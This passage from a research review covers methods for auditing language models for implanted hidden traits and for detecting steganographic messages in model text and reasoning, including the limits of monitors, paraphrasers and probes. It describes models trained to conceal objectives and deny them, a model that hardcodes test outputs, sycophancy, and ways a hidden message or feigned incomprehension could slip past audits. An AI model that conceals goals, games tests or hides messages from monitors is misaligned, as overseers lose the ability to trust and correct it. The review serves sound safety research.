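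Those traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting that arises because all the fine-tuning examples share a theme. They warn that this may make narrowly fine-tuned models unrealistic test cases.

Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods under this kind of dilution. They used versions of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on false facts about cakes, with zero to two parts of ordinary text for each part of cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent that saw those tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately than one that saw the activation results. The comparison covers one small model and one implanted subject, and other language models assigned all the scores. Dilution also created false leads by raising the logits of pornographic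 words in many cases, perhaps because the added text contained some.

Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a model built to resist auditing. In an "auditing game" organised by other researchers, teams had to discover a model's hidden objective, and some failed after tens of hours. Kocher and colleagues used an open copy of that model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Its makers trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers get high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to hide these beliefs.

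On ordinary web text, "AI" was among the 100 most raised tokens in about 60% of contexts, which fits the common theme of the beliefs. "Kotlin" was on the list in 15% of contexts, which matches a belief that reward models dislike a certain feature of code in the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" was on the list in 12.5%, which matches a belief that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Overall, the reported tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Multilingual text raised colour words, which matches a belief that Spanish answers score higher if they name a colour. School maths problems raised "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

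The researchers had a list of the possible beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without the list would see "aluminium", "iron" and "calcium" and might suspect an interest in chemistry or nutrition. The actual belief is that reward models give higher scores to answers that include the atomic number of any element they mention. An auditor can use the tokens to decide what to ask about first, and Kocher and colleagues recommend the method only as a first step in an audit.

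They got a similar result with a model trained to hint at the word "smile" without ever saying it. The tokens whose probabilities rose most included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis". As with secret words in stories, training a model to avoid a word can still raise the probability of words associated with it.

### With a dataset and the original model

Sometimes an auditor has only the original model and text written by a suspect model based on it. If a system prompt gave the suspect model its trait, the auditor can search for the prompt with the lowest loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the original model gives the text under that prompt. Hu and colleagues showed that the suspect model's own prompt has the lowest expected loss.

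To prove that no other prompt does equally well, they extended Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem from a model's internal states to its next-token distributions. Like the original, the extended theorem guarantees that there is a difference, but not how large it is.

In their experiments, teachers based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote lists of numbers, each with a system prompt to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The original model's average loss on these lists was 0.410 with the teacher's true prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt. The loss formula uses natural logarithms, so the losses are in nats. They are almost certainly averages per token, since a loss of 0.41 nats for a whole list would mean the model could nearly predict the list in advance. If so, the true prompt lowers the loss by 0.106 nats, or 0.153 bits, per token.

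At that rate, an auditor needs about 65 tokens, or a few lists, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the true prompt over the default. Each dataset had 10,000 lists, so an auditor who thought of testing the right prompt would have far more evidence than necessary. The difficulty is finding that prompt among all the prompts anyone could write.

Hu and colleagues' search method, SALVE, has three stages:

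- **Soft prompt.** They replace the system prompt with 128 lists of numbers, in the place where the model would normally look up a list of numbers for each token. They adjust these by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed, until the model gives the dataset as high a probability as possible. The result need not correspond to any words.
- **Verbalisation.** They leave the soft prompt in place and ask the model to write out its system prompt. This often works, but sometimes the model answers with a generic prompt about being a helpful assistant, or repeats the request.
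- **Beam search.** They build the written prompt one sentence at a time. In each round the model proposes 16 next sentences for each of the four best partial prompts. They then use each of the 64 candidates as an ordinary system prompt, measure the loss on 256 examples from the dataset, and keep the best four. After 12 rounds they choose the prompt with the lowest loss at any point.

The researchers ran SALVE five times on each of the four datasets, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When they gave the recovered prompts to the original model, it stated the teacher's preference 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the true prompts and 5% under the default.

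| System prompt | Average loss (nats per token) | Recovered prompts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's true prompt | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also uses verbalisation | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA, a gradient search without verbalisation | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – |

None of the seven methods without verbalisation named the animal in any run, although some fit the data quite well. GBDA's prompts were gibberish, but they closed 60% of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the true one, compared with 75% for SALVE's. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a prompt describes the trait. Much of SALVE's success comes from making the model write its explanation in readable sentences, and nobody fully understands why models can do this.

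SALVE can also find a trait in data from which a student learns almost nothing, as with the two Llama-3 students. An auditor can run it before anyone trains on the data.

It also had some success with preference data selected to convey either flattery or a wish to harm people. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which a separate auditor model could usually guess the trait. The auditor could almost never do this with prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs. But one prompt from the flattery data contained both a promise to "only compliment you" and a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs", which an auditor who didn't already know the trait might have investigated instead of the flattery.

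A single prompt is likely to describe only the strongest influence on a dataset, and the researchers built every dataset to contain a single influence. The proof also assumes that a system prompt caused the trait. If the teacher acquired the trait through training, the search can at best find the prompt that most closely imitates the change in weights. SALVE did recover traits from teachers that had a steering vector instead of a prompt, so an imitation can be good enough for simple preferences. A short prompt may not be able to describe a goal that a model pursues differently in different situations.

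### With several datasets from one teacher

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents STIFLE, a method for finding what a teacher's datasets have in common. STIFLE analyses the weights of student models, so it examines the teacher's token choices only through their effect on training.

The auditor has the teacher write datasets for several different tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each. Dataset $j$ changes the weights by $\Delta_j$. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change and $S$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the changes vary from one dataset to another. The estimated direction of the trait is

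$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ roughly divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 10, 2 and 6 units in the direction of some skill, and by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 units in the perpendicular direction of the trait. The average change is 6 units of skill and 1 of trait, so it mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 10.7 and 0.005. Dividing by them gives 0.56 for the skill and 200 for the trait, so the estimate now points almost exactly along the trait.

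The method relies on three assumptions. Every dataset must push the student along the trait in the same direction, and more evenly than along any skill. Datasets that strengthen a skill more must not also transmit the trait more. Changes specific to one task must roughly cancel when averaged. Under these conditions, the share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is at most

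$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2$$

plus a small error, where $\rho$ is the variance of a direction across datasets divided by the square of its average. If the trait varies a tenth as much as any skill on this measure, the share is about 1%.

Egan and colleagues tested animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ten tasks, including number lists, maths reasoning, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and then subtracted it from the weights of the student trained on the tenth. When they subtracted the right amount, the preference disappeared and the student performed its task about as well as before.

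To find out what an unknown direction means, they changed the weights much more:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's weights, $\Delta$ is the student's change, and $\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle$ is how far that change goes along the estimated direction. An $\alpha$ of 1 removes the direction entirely. When $\alpha$ was between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions like "What is the capital of France?" At higher values it wrote nonsense.

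At an $\alpha$ of 6, the model's movement along the trait is minus five times the student's original movement. This strong push away from the trait makes the model mention the animal instead of avoiding it. The test evidently reveals what the trait is about, but not the teacher's attitude toward it.

Students themselves often fail to learn whether their teacher loved or hated a subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), some teachers loved a subject and others hated it, and all of them wrote only numbers. Students of cat-hating teachers named a cat as an animal they love 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher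 hated it. For nearly every student, the researchers could identify the subject by translating that student's weight changes into words.

To identify a hidden goal, an auditor has to know both its subject and the model's attitude toward that subject. A raised probability for "shutdown" might not distinguish a model whose goal is to avoid being shut down from one whose goal is to make shutdown easy.

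STIFLE always produces some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so an auditor has to interpret the result. It can also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others. Egan and colleagues argue that this failure is mostly harmless, since a student is unlikely to inherit such a trait reliably. Their argument is less reassuring about the teacher, because a goal it pursues only when it has an opportunity could barely affect nine datasets and still matter in a tenth. Egan and colleagues did not test conditional traits such as backdoors. The method can also fail if the trait helps with the tasks. A desire for approval, for example, might make a model write better summaries, and the trait would then vary with the skill.

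### Which traits an audit can detect

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studied three kinds of trait and found that each needs a different audit.

In a small image classifier, it was possible to predict, before training a student, how much of its teacher's ability it would acquire. The prediction compares the direction of the student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher's weights had moved. Cloud and colleagues' theorem suggests that the first step has to point at least partly toward the teacher. Across 54 versions of the experiment, how closely the two directions matched had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the student's eventual accuracy.

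The comparison did not help with a language model taught to favour a single token. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour "seven" and trained a student on the teacher's next-token distributions, but left "seven" out of the training objective. In Pythia-410M, the student's probability of writing "seven" still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. The student picked up the preference through tokens whose output weights overlap with those of "seven", such as "six" and "eight". When Madl edited the weights for "seven" to remove this overlap, the probability of "seven" fell below 0.1%. The overlap had a much smaller effect when the student trained on ordinary lists of numbers, where the probability of a favoured digit rose only to about 1.7%.

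An auditor can detect this kind of trait after training by comparing the student with its base model and looking for tokens that have become unusually likely. Diff Mining makes essentially the same comparison.

The third trait was sycophancy, which Madl measured by how much more readily a model agrees with users' false statements. The training objective left out the words that signal agreement or correction, but the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Four audits failed to detect it in two families of models. A sycophantic model says "yes" to one user and "no" to another, depending on what each believes, so there may be no consistently favored token for a scan of ordinary text to find.

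Goals are probably more like sycophancy than a fondness for "seven", because how a model pursues a goal depends on its circumstances. Madl warns that an audit suited to one kind of trait can give false reassurance about another.

### How auditing tools perform on implanted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of auditing tools among these studies. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

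The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and use one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
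| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's weights or activations. They sample text in situations where the model's training not to confess has less effect. For example, one tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model that flattered Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

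How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. No tool raised the success rate on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

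The tool closest to reading token probabilities was the logit lens, which converts a model's activations partway through its calculation into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. It gave little benefit on any group of models. But the logit lens is applied to one model at a time, and none of the tools compares a model's final token probabilities before and after fine-tuning, so the benchmark doesn't show how well an agent would do with Diff Mining.

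It does suggest that such an agent might fail to make use of the evidence it gets. One suspect model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the right output only for the test cases. A tool that breaks activations into interpretable features correctly found features about competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found this repeatedly, and call it a gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent does with it. An agent would have just as much to interpret in a list of tokens that includes "Kotlin" and "chocolate".

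### Different goals can predict the same text

None of these methods can detect a goal that doesn't change any of the token probabilities the auditor measures in the contexts tested. The colour words, for example, appeared among the top tokens only when the researchers used multilingual text. Fine-tuning often affects unrelated text, as it did with the 52 false beliefs, but the effect may be too small to find.

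A deeper problem arises even when the probabilities do change. The usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards good replies and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(p,o)\right] - \beta\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid p)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid p)\big)$$

where $R(p,o)$ is the reward for reply $o$ to prompt $p$, $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training finds the best possible solution, its probabilities satisfy

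$$R(p,o) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(o \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)} + c(p)$$

where $c(p)$ depends only on the prompt. An auditor with both models could therefore calculate how much more reward one reply earned than another, apart from the unknown scale $\beta$. This is about the best case for reading an objective from token probabilities. Real training stops short of the best solution, and often has several stages with different rewards.

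Even a perfect calculation would recover the reward only for the prompts the auditor examined. Two models might both answer honestly, one because honesty is its goal and the other to keep people's trust until it has a chance to act differently. They could have the same probabilities and earn the same rewards on every prompt that offers no such chance.

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour call this non-identifiability, which means that several reward functions fit the same evidence. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, try to measure it. They take pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from a model trained on some reward ($o^+$) and one from the original model ($o^-$). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers $\phi(o)$ that a language model uses to represent a reply, and that the probability of preferring the trained model's reply is

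$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)]\big)$$

where $\theta$ contains the unknown weights, $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Instead of choosing one set of weights, they calculate how plausible every set is given the data. A wide spread of plausible weights means that many different rewards could explain the replies.

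They tried this on models trained by reinforcement learning to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. The spread narrowed over five rounds of data. They then used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing repetitive or broken text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did. The results were weaker for a helpfulness reward. The inferred version scored the trained model's reply higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

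A narrower spread shows only that fewer rewards of the assumed form fit the data. The spread would normally narrow as data accumulate, even if the true reward had some other form. Similarly, an observer with the wrong model of a token's frequency can become certain of a secret that doesn't exist. Bou and colleagues also knew which reward they were looking for, and their models pursued it openly.

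The implanted traits in the other studies are artificial in a different way, because researchers chose them in advance, trained the models on them directly, and knew during each test that there was something to find. None of the audited models had developed a goal of its own during reinforcement learning and then concealed it. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to detect than the ones they implanted. The dilution experiments give a reason to expect this, since adding ordinary text to the training data removed most of the trace that Minder and colleagues had found in the activations.

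## Can a deliberately hidden message be detected?

Someone who hides a message on purpose can choose a form that the usual checks miss. Several groups, including Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, have fine-tuned models to encode short secrets from their prompts in natural-looking text. In theory, a message can use nearly all of a text's entropy without changing how often any text appears.

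*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes three things a model might do: hide a given message in harmless text, reason in a strange-looking form that people can't read, or reason inside text that looks like an answer to an unrelated question. The third was the hardest for models to learn, probably because the text has to support a calculation and also look innocent.

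### Comparing text with a reference

The classical approach compares a suspicious text with innocent ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden in the prisoners' problem as someone choosing between two hypotheses. Either a letter came from $P_C$, the distribution of innocent letters, or it came from $P_S$, the distribution of letters with hidden messages. A system is $\varepsilon$-secure if

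$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S) \le \varepsilon$$

The warden can accuse innocent prisoners, with probability $\alpha$, or miss a hidden message, with probability $\beta$. Whatever test the warden uses, the KL divergence limits how small both can be:

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 bits, a warden who never makes a false accusation will miss at least 93% of hidden messages, and one who accepts a 5% rate of false accusations will still miss at least 82%.

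These limits apply to a single letter. A small divergence per letter protects a long correspondence much less, because the divergences add up. If the prisoners exchange 100 independent letters and all of them contain messages, the total can reach 10 bits, which lowers the first warden's minimum rate of misses from 93% to 0.1%.

If the two distributions are identical, $\varepsilon$ is zero and examining more letters doesn't help detect the message. Yan and Murawaki's method meets this standard in theory, but real programs may not, because computers round numbers. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues that found statistical traces in implementations of theoretically secure methods.

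The test also depends on choosing the right innocent letters for comparison. Cachin points out that an encrypted message is perfectly secure by this definition if innocent letters consist of random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. The innocent letters should also come from the same circumstances as the suspect ones. If the news affects what innocent prisoners write, the warden should compare letters written on the same day. For a language model, that means comparing replies to the same prompt.

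Fine-tuning makes a reference harder to choose. It changes a model's probabilities whatever its purpose, so a difference from the original model is not evidence of a hidden message. Westphal and colleagues calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token while its distribution moved only 0.038 bits from the original, far less than fine-tuning normally moves it. This is a best case for whoever hides the message, because the calculation assumes that the token the message calls for is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3. Ten bits can take 1,024 equally likely values, and the second choice would rarely encode the right one. Their more practical evidence is that most of their own models stayed within the range of change that heavy fine-tuning produces.

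No agreed reference exists for what innocent reasoning looks like in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. An auditor can't collect examples of innocent reasoning without already knowing which examples are innocent. Anwar and colleagues add that normal reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes uses words in its reasoning so oddly that nobody knows whether they mean anything. Odd wording is also an unreliable sign of a hidden message, because it can be a harmless by-product of training, and text that does hide a message can look normal.

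### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose detecting hidden messages by looking at what readers can do with a text. People hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help someone who can read it more than someone who can't. This difference may be measurable even if the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text.

Their measure starts from usable information. Mutual information is the same whether or not a reader can make sense of a text. Usable information counts only what a particular kind of reader can exploit. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to some task, $X$ the description of the task, and $Z$ the suspicious text. If $U_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the best average score that readers of type $\mathcal V$ can get without the text, the usable information is

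$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = U_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, Z) - U_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The score can be accuracy or anything else the auditor cares about. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow when someone processes the text. For example, translating a French document makes it useful to a reader who knows no French, without adding any facts.

The auditor then compares two readers. The receiver is the model that may know the code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. The steganographic gap is the difference between what the text is worth to each, and the normalised gap expresses this as a share of its worth to the receiver:

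$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each answer 50% of a set of questions correctly without the text. With the text, the receiver answers 80% correctly and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 30 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 20/30, or two thirds, which means that two thirds of the text's benefit to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

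When the suspicious text is a model's own reasoning, the sender and the receiver are the same model. The auditor collects that model's reasoning on many problems, then gives each problem to both models, once with the reasoning and once without it. Both must answer immediately so that they can't replace the supplied reasoning with their own.

The classical test is the special case where the task is to decide whether a text contains a message. If half the texts do and the receiver can always tell which, the normalised gap is one minus the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without messages. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so a perfectly hidden message gives the largest possible gap. The auditor still has to get the receiver to reveal what it knows.

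### How the gap behaves in experiments

Current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues mostly created the difference between the readers artificially. In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B served as both readers, but as the sentinel it saw a version of the reasoning in which the researchers had disguised some of the words. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when every word was readable to 1 when none was, so the measure does respond to the amount of disguise, although no model was hiding anything in this test.

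In a more realistic test, researchers trained three small models to track a coin through a series of flips. One reasoned openly, and the other two used private codes of different sizes. When the model with the larger code was the receiver and the open model was the sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. It was about zero when the same model played both parts. In two other pairings, the sentinels lacked the same number of code words as each other, but the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. An auditor therefore has to measure how much a sentinel understands, because the code alone doesn't show it.

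GPT-4.1, the largest model trained, learned to write reasoning in a cipher from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. The reasoning described a program with a backdoor, and the task was to find the secret input that triggers it. The gap grew with the amount of training. It was smaller when the sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5, so the most capable sentinel available is not always the best one. Models from the same family may share patterns that help them read each other's ciphers, or GPT-5 may have been less likely to help.

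The choice of task matters as much. In one test, the researchers disguised the words in a model's reasoning about maths and science problems but left the numbers readable. When the task was to give the right answer, the gap was close to zero, because the numbers were enough to work it out. The gap was much larger when the task was to say whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated.

When made to think for longer about the coin problems, the sentinel also worked out the code more often, and the gap shrank. A large gap may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard enough to read the text.

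A text can contain a signal even when there is no gap between how well the trained model and the original model can read it. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, although nationality determined the correct decision in every case. The model learned to write more favourably about applicants of one nationality than the other. Given these summaries, the trained model and the original both predicted the decision correctly about 88% of the time. Any competent reader could pick up the slant, so the measure does not count it as steganography.

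### What the gap can miss

Anwar and colleagues prove that a hidden message can produce a gap of zero in two cases. In one, the message is useful only in combination with something missing from the test. Suppose a hidden note indicates whether the right answer will match a signal that appears only after deployment. During the test, the note is useless even to a receiver that can read it. The signal could be as subtle as the model's belief about whether anyone is evaluating it.

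The other proof shows that for any finite list of tasks an auditor tries, some message could have no bearing on any of them. For example, a watermark that identifies the company behind a text doesn't help anyone answer questions about the text's subject. A longer list still helps, because adding a task can shrink the set of messages that escape detection but never enlarge it. Even a single bit can produce a large gap if an important decision depends on it.

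A model might also defeat the test by pretending not to understand its own text. Anwar and colleagues did not test a model that tried this, but they argue that it would be difficult to do well. Ignoring the text entirely would look suspicious, so the model would have to imitate the sentinel's score, which is hard if it doesn't know which sentinel the auditor is using.

A positive gap also doesn't prove intent. In one of their examples, a noisy measurement contains no hidden message. A receiver that interprets it sensibly is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel too weak to interpret it is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 percentage points. They recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. Even then, the code could be accidental, as with the number lists that leaked a PIN.

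### Paraphrasing the text

Paraphrasing can test for hidden messages without a sentinel. If a model's reasoning works less well after another model rewrites it, some of its value may have been in the exact wording. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic used a version of this test on Claude Opus 4.6, following a design by Fabien Roger. The tester collects reasoning that led to correct answers, has another model paraphrase it, and trains one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well, the reasoning probably didn't depend on hidden content in the wording.

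This conclusion holds only if a paraphraser can remove every hidden message and keep all the legitimate content. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways. Two used formatting, two used wording or sentence structure, and two used the summary's meaning. The same model learned to read the summaries and decide on the loans. Without any clue to nationality, a reader could get about 70% of the decisions right.

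| Where the message was | Correct decisions, original summaries | After a mild paraphrase | After an aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording or sentence structure | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild paraphraser, whose instructions were adapted from Roger's, fully removed only one of the six messages. The aggressive one disrupted all four that did not depend on meaning, but it also damaged the facts in 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. Neither had much effect on messages carried by meaning, and a perfect paraphraser would have none, because it would preserve the meaning.

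Either result of the test is therefore ambiguous. If the two trained copies do equally well, there may have been no message, or the message may have survived the paraphrase. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a message or damaged the reasoning. Roger had also warned that the results were hard to interpret. The researchers planted the messages in these experiments. A code that a model developed by itself might be less tidy and easier to disrupt.

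The steganographic gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across the six messages. At least one figure was initially too high because the unfamiliar style of the summaries lowered the sentinel's accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding. The comparison is also biased towards finding a gap, because the researchers knew which decision the hidden nationality would affect.

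Paraphrasing may be more useful as a defence than as a test. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coded coin reasoning so that the sentinel could use it too, penalising the model when the receiver's answer changed. This nearly eliminated the gap between the two, and the receiver still benefited from the text.

### Asking another model for its opinion

The easiest check is to have a second model read the text and rate how suspicious it looks. Tailor and colleagues gave a monitor model a prompt and a reply, without the hidden message or the instructions for hiding it, and had it score the reply from 0 to 10. They compared these scores with scores for the monitored model's ordinary replies to the same prompts.

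The results differed greatly between two groups of texts by Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the model received the same instructions for hiding messages in both. In one group, a text with a hidden message scored higher than an ordinary one 98% of the time, counting ties as half. In the other group, the figure was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups contained different prompts, so the form of the message may not explain the whole difference.

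A monitor of this kind needs no access to the model's weights, but it measures only how odd the text looks. It will miss a message hidden in fluent text and may flag clumsy text that contains no message. An auditor also needs ordinary replies to set the score that counts as suspicious, so they still have to find a reference.

### Looking at the activations

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for the secret before it reaches the text. Finding it there doesn't prove that the model is deliberately hiding a message, because a linear probe could read most of a PIN from the activations of an ordinary model that was only trying to keep the PIN private. Westphal and colleagues therefore compared fine-tuned models that hid secrets with the original models.

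One set of probes predicted each bit of the hidden message from activations recorded while the model wrote. At the final layer, they were right 95% to 100% of the time for most of the fine-tuned models and about 60% of the time for the original models. An auditor must know the encoding scheme to use these probes. Other probes work without that knowledge and predict a list of numbers representing the secret. For one Llama model, the similarity between the predicted and actual numbers rose from 0.18 before fine-tuning to 0.51 after.

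Mixing ordinary data into the training set removed most of the traces that Minder and colleagues found, but it had little effect here. When ordinary instructions made up a quarter of the training data, the bit probes were still at least 96% accurate in 15 of 16 cases. A larger share might have had more effect.

The researchers also ran a control in which they scrambled the message so that nobody could decode it from the text. The bit probes then detected the fine-tuning in only three of eight cases. The probes that predicted the secret still worked, except on fully fine-tuned versions of Ministral-8B. A model can therefore show internal signs of encoding even when the message can't be decoded from its output.

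*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) tested probes on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In its first set of experiments, at least one of two probe types detected each model trained to hide messages, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. These models' average scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by only 0.8% to 6.4%, so benchmarks would have been a poor way to find them.

Probes need the model's weights, a clean version for comparison, and known secrets of the right kind to train on. A customer who sees only text can't use them, and an auditor who trains probes on passwords may miss a message about something else. Westphal and colleagues also think future training methods might avoid detection. They compared their models with the originals but not with models fine-tuned to use the same secrets innocently, so it is hard to say how often their method would flag a harmless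 model.

### When nobody can decode the message

Many studies measure steganography by whether a second model can recover the message. If it can't, the first model may have failed to encode the message or the second may have failed to decode it. Tailor and colleagues distinguished between these failures in October 2026, using 7,200 texts by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received phrases of up to four words and one of six sets of instructions for hiding them, and later tried to decode its own texts.

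The researchers also wrote a program that was given the phrase and checked whether fixed rules could reconstruct it from the text. At first the program looked only for forms that followed directly from the instructions, and it found the phrase in 3,331 texts. After examining the texts, the researchers added rules for patterns that the instructions had not specified, and the program found the phrase in 706 more. Gemini had written 675 of these 706 texts, and the added rules moved it from last to first among the three models in the share of texts with a confirmed message.

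The models had decoded 647 of those 706 texts, so the original checker had missed messages that another reader could recover. In 168 texts, however, the expanded program could reconstruct the phrase but the model that wrote the text could not. An auditor who relied on either method alone would have missed some messages.

Even the two methods together leave gaps. In 946 texts, the models recovered the phrase although it did not appear openly and the expanded program found no trace of it. Some of these texts may contain patterns that nobody has identified. The program also searched for a known phrase, an advantage that a real auditor lacks.

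A match with the program's rules shows that someone could reconstruct the phrase, but not that the model hid it that way on purpose. Most of the matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the added rules produced no matches when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated phrases.

Different models can reach opposite conclusions about the same text. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 of the hidden phrases, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Much of the difficulty was in finding the hidden symbols. On another set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract them raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30. An untrained sentinel's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence that the text doesn't contain one.

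Successful decoding can also mislead, because the model may not have read every letter. When the researchers edited 58 of the texts to change one character of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 cases and the edited one in four. For example, it decoded "meeia molds us" as "media molds us", apparently filling in a likely phrase. When the researchers replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was not simply guessing.

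The same distinction applies to defences. If a model can no longer decode a message after someone paraphrases the text, the paraphrase may have destroyed the message or only made it harder for that model to read. Tailor and colleagues recommend checking for the message separately before and after any such defence.
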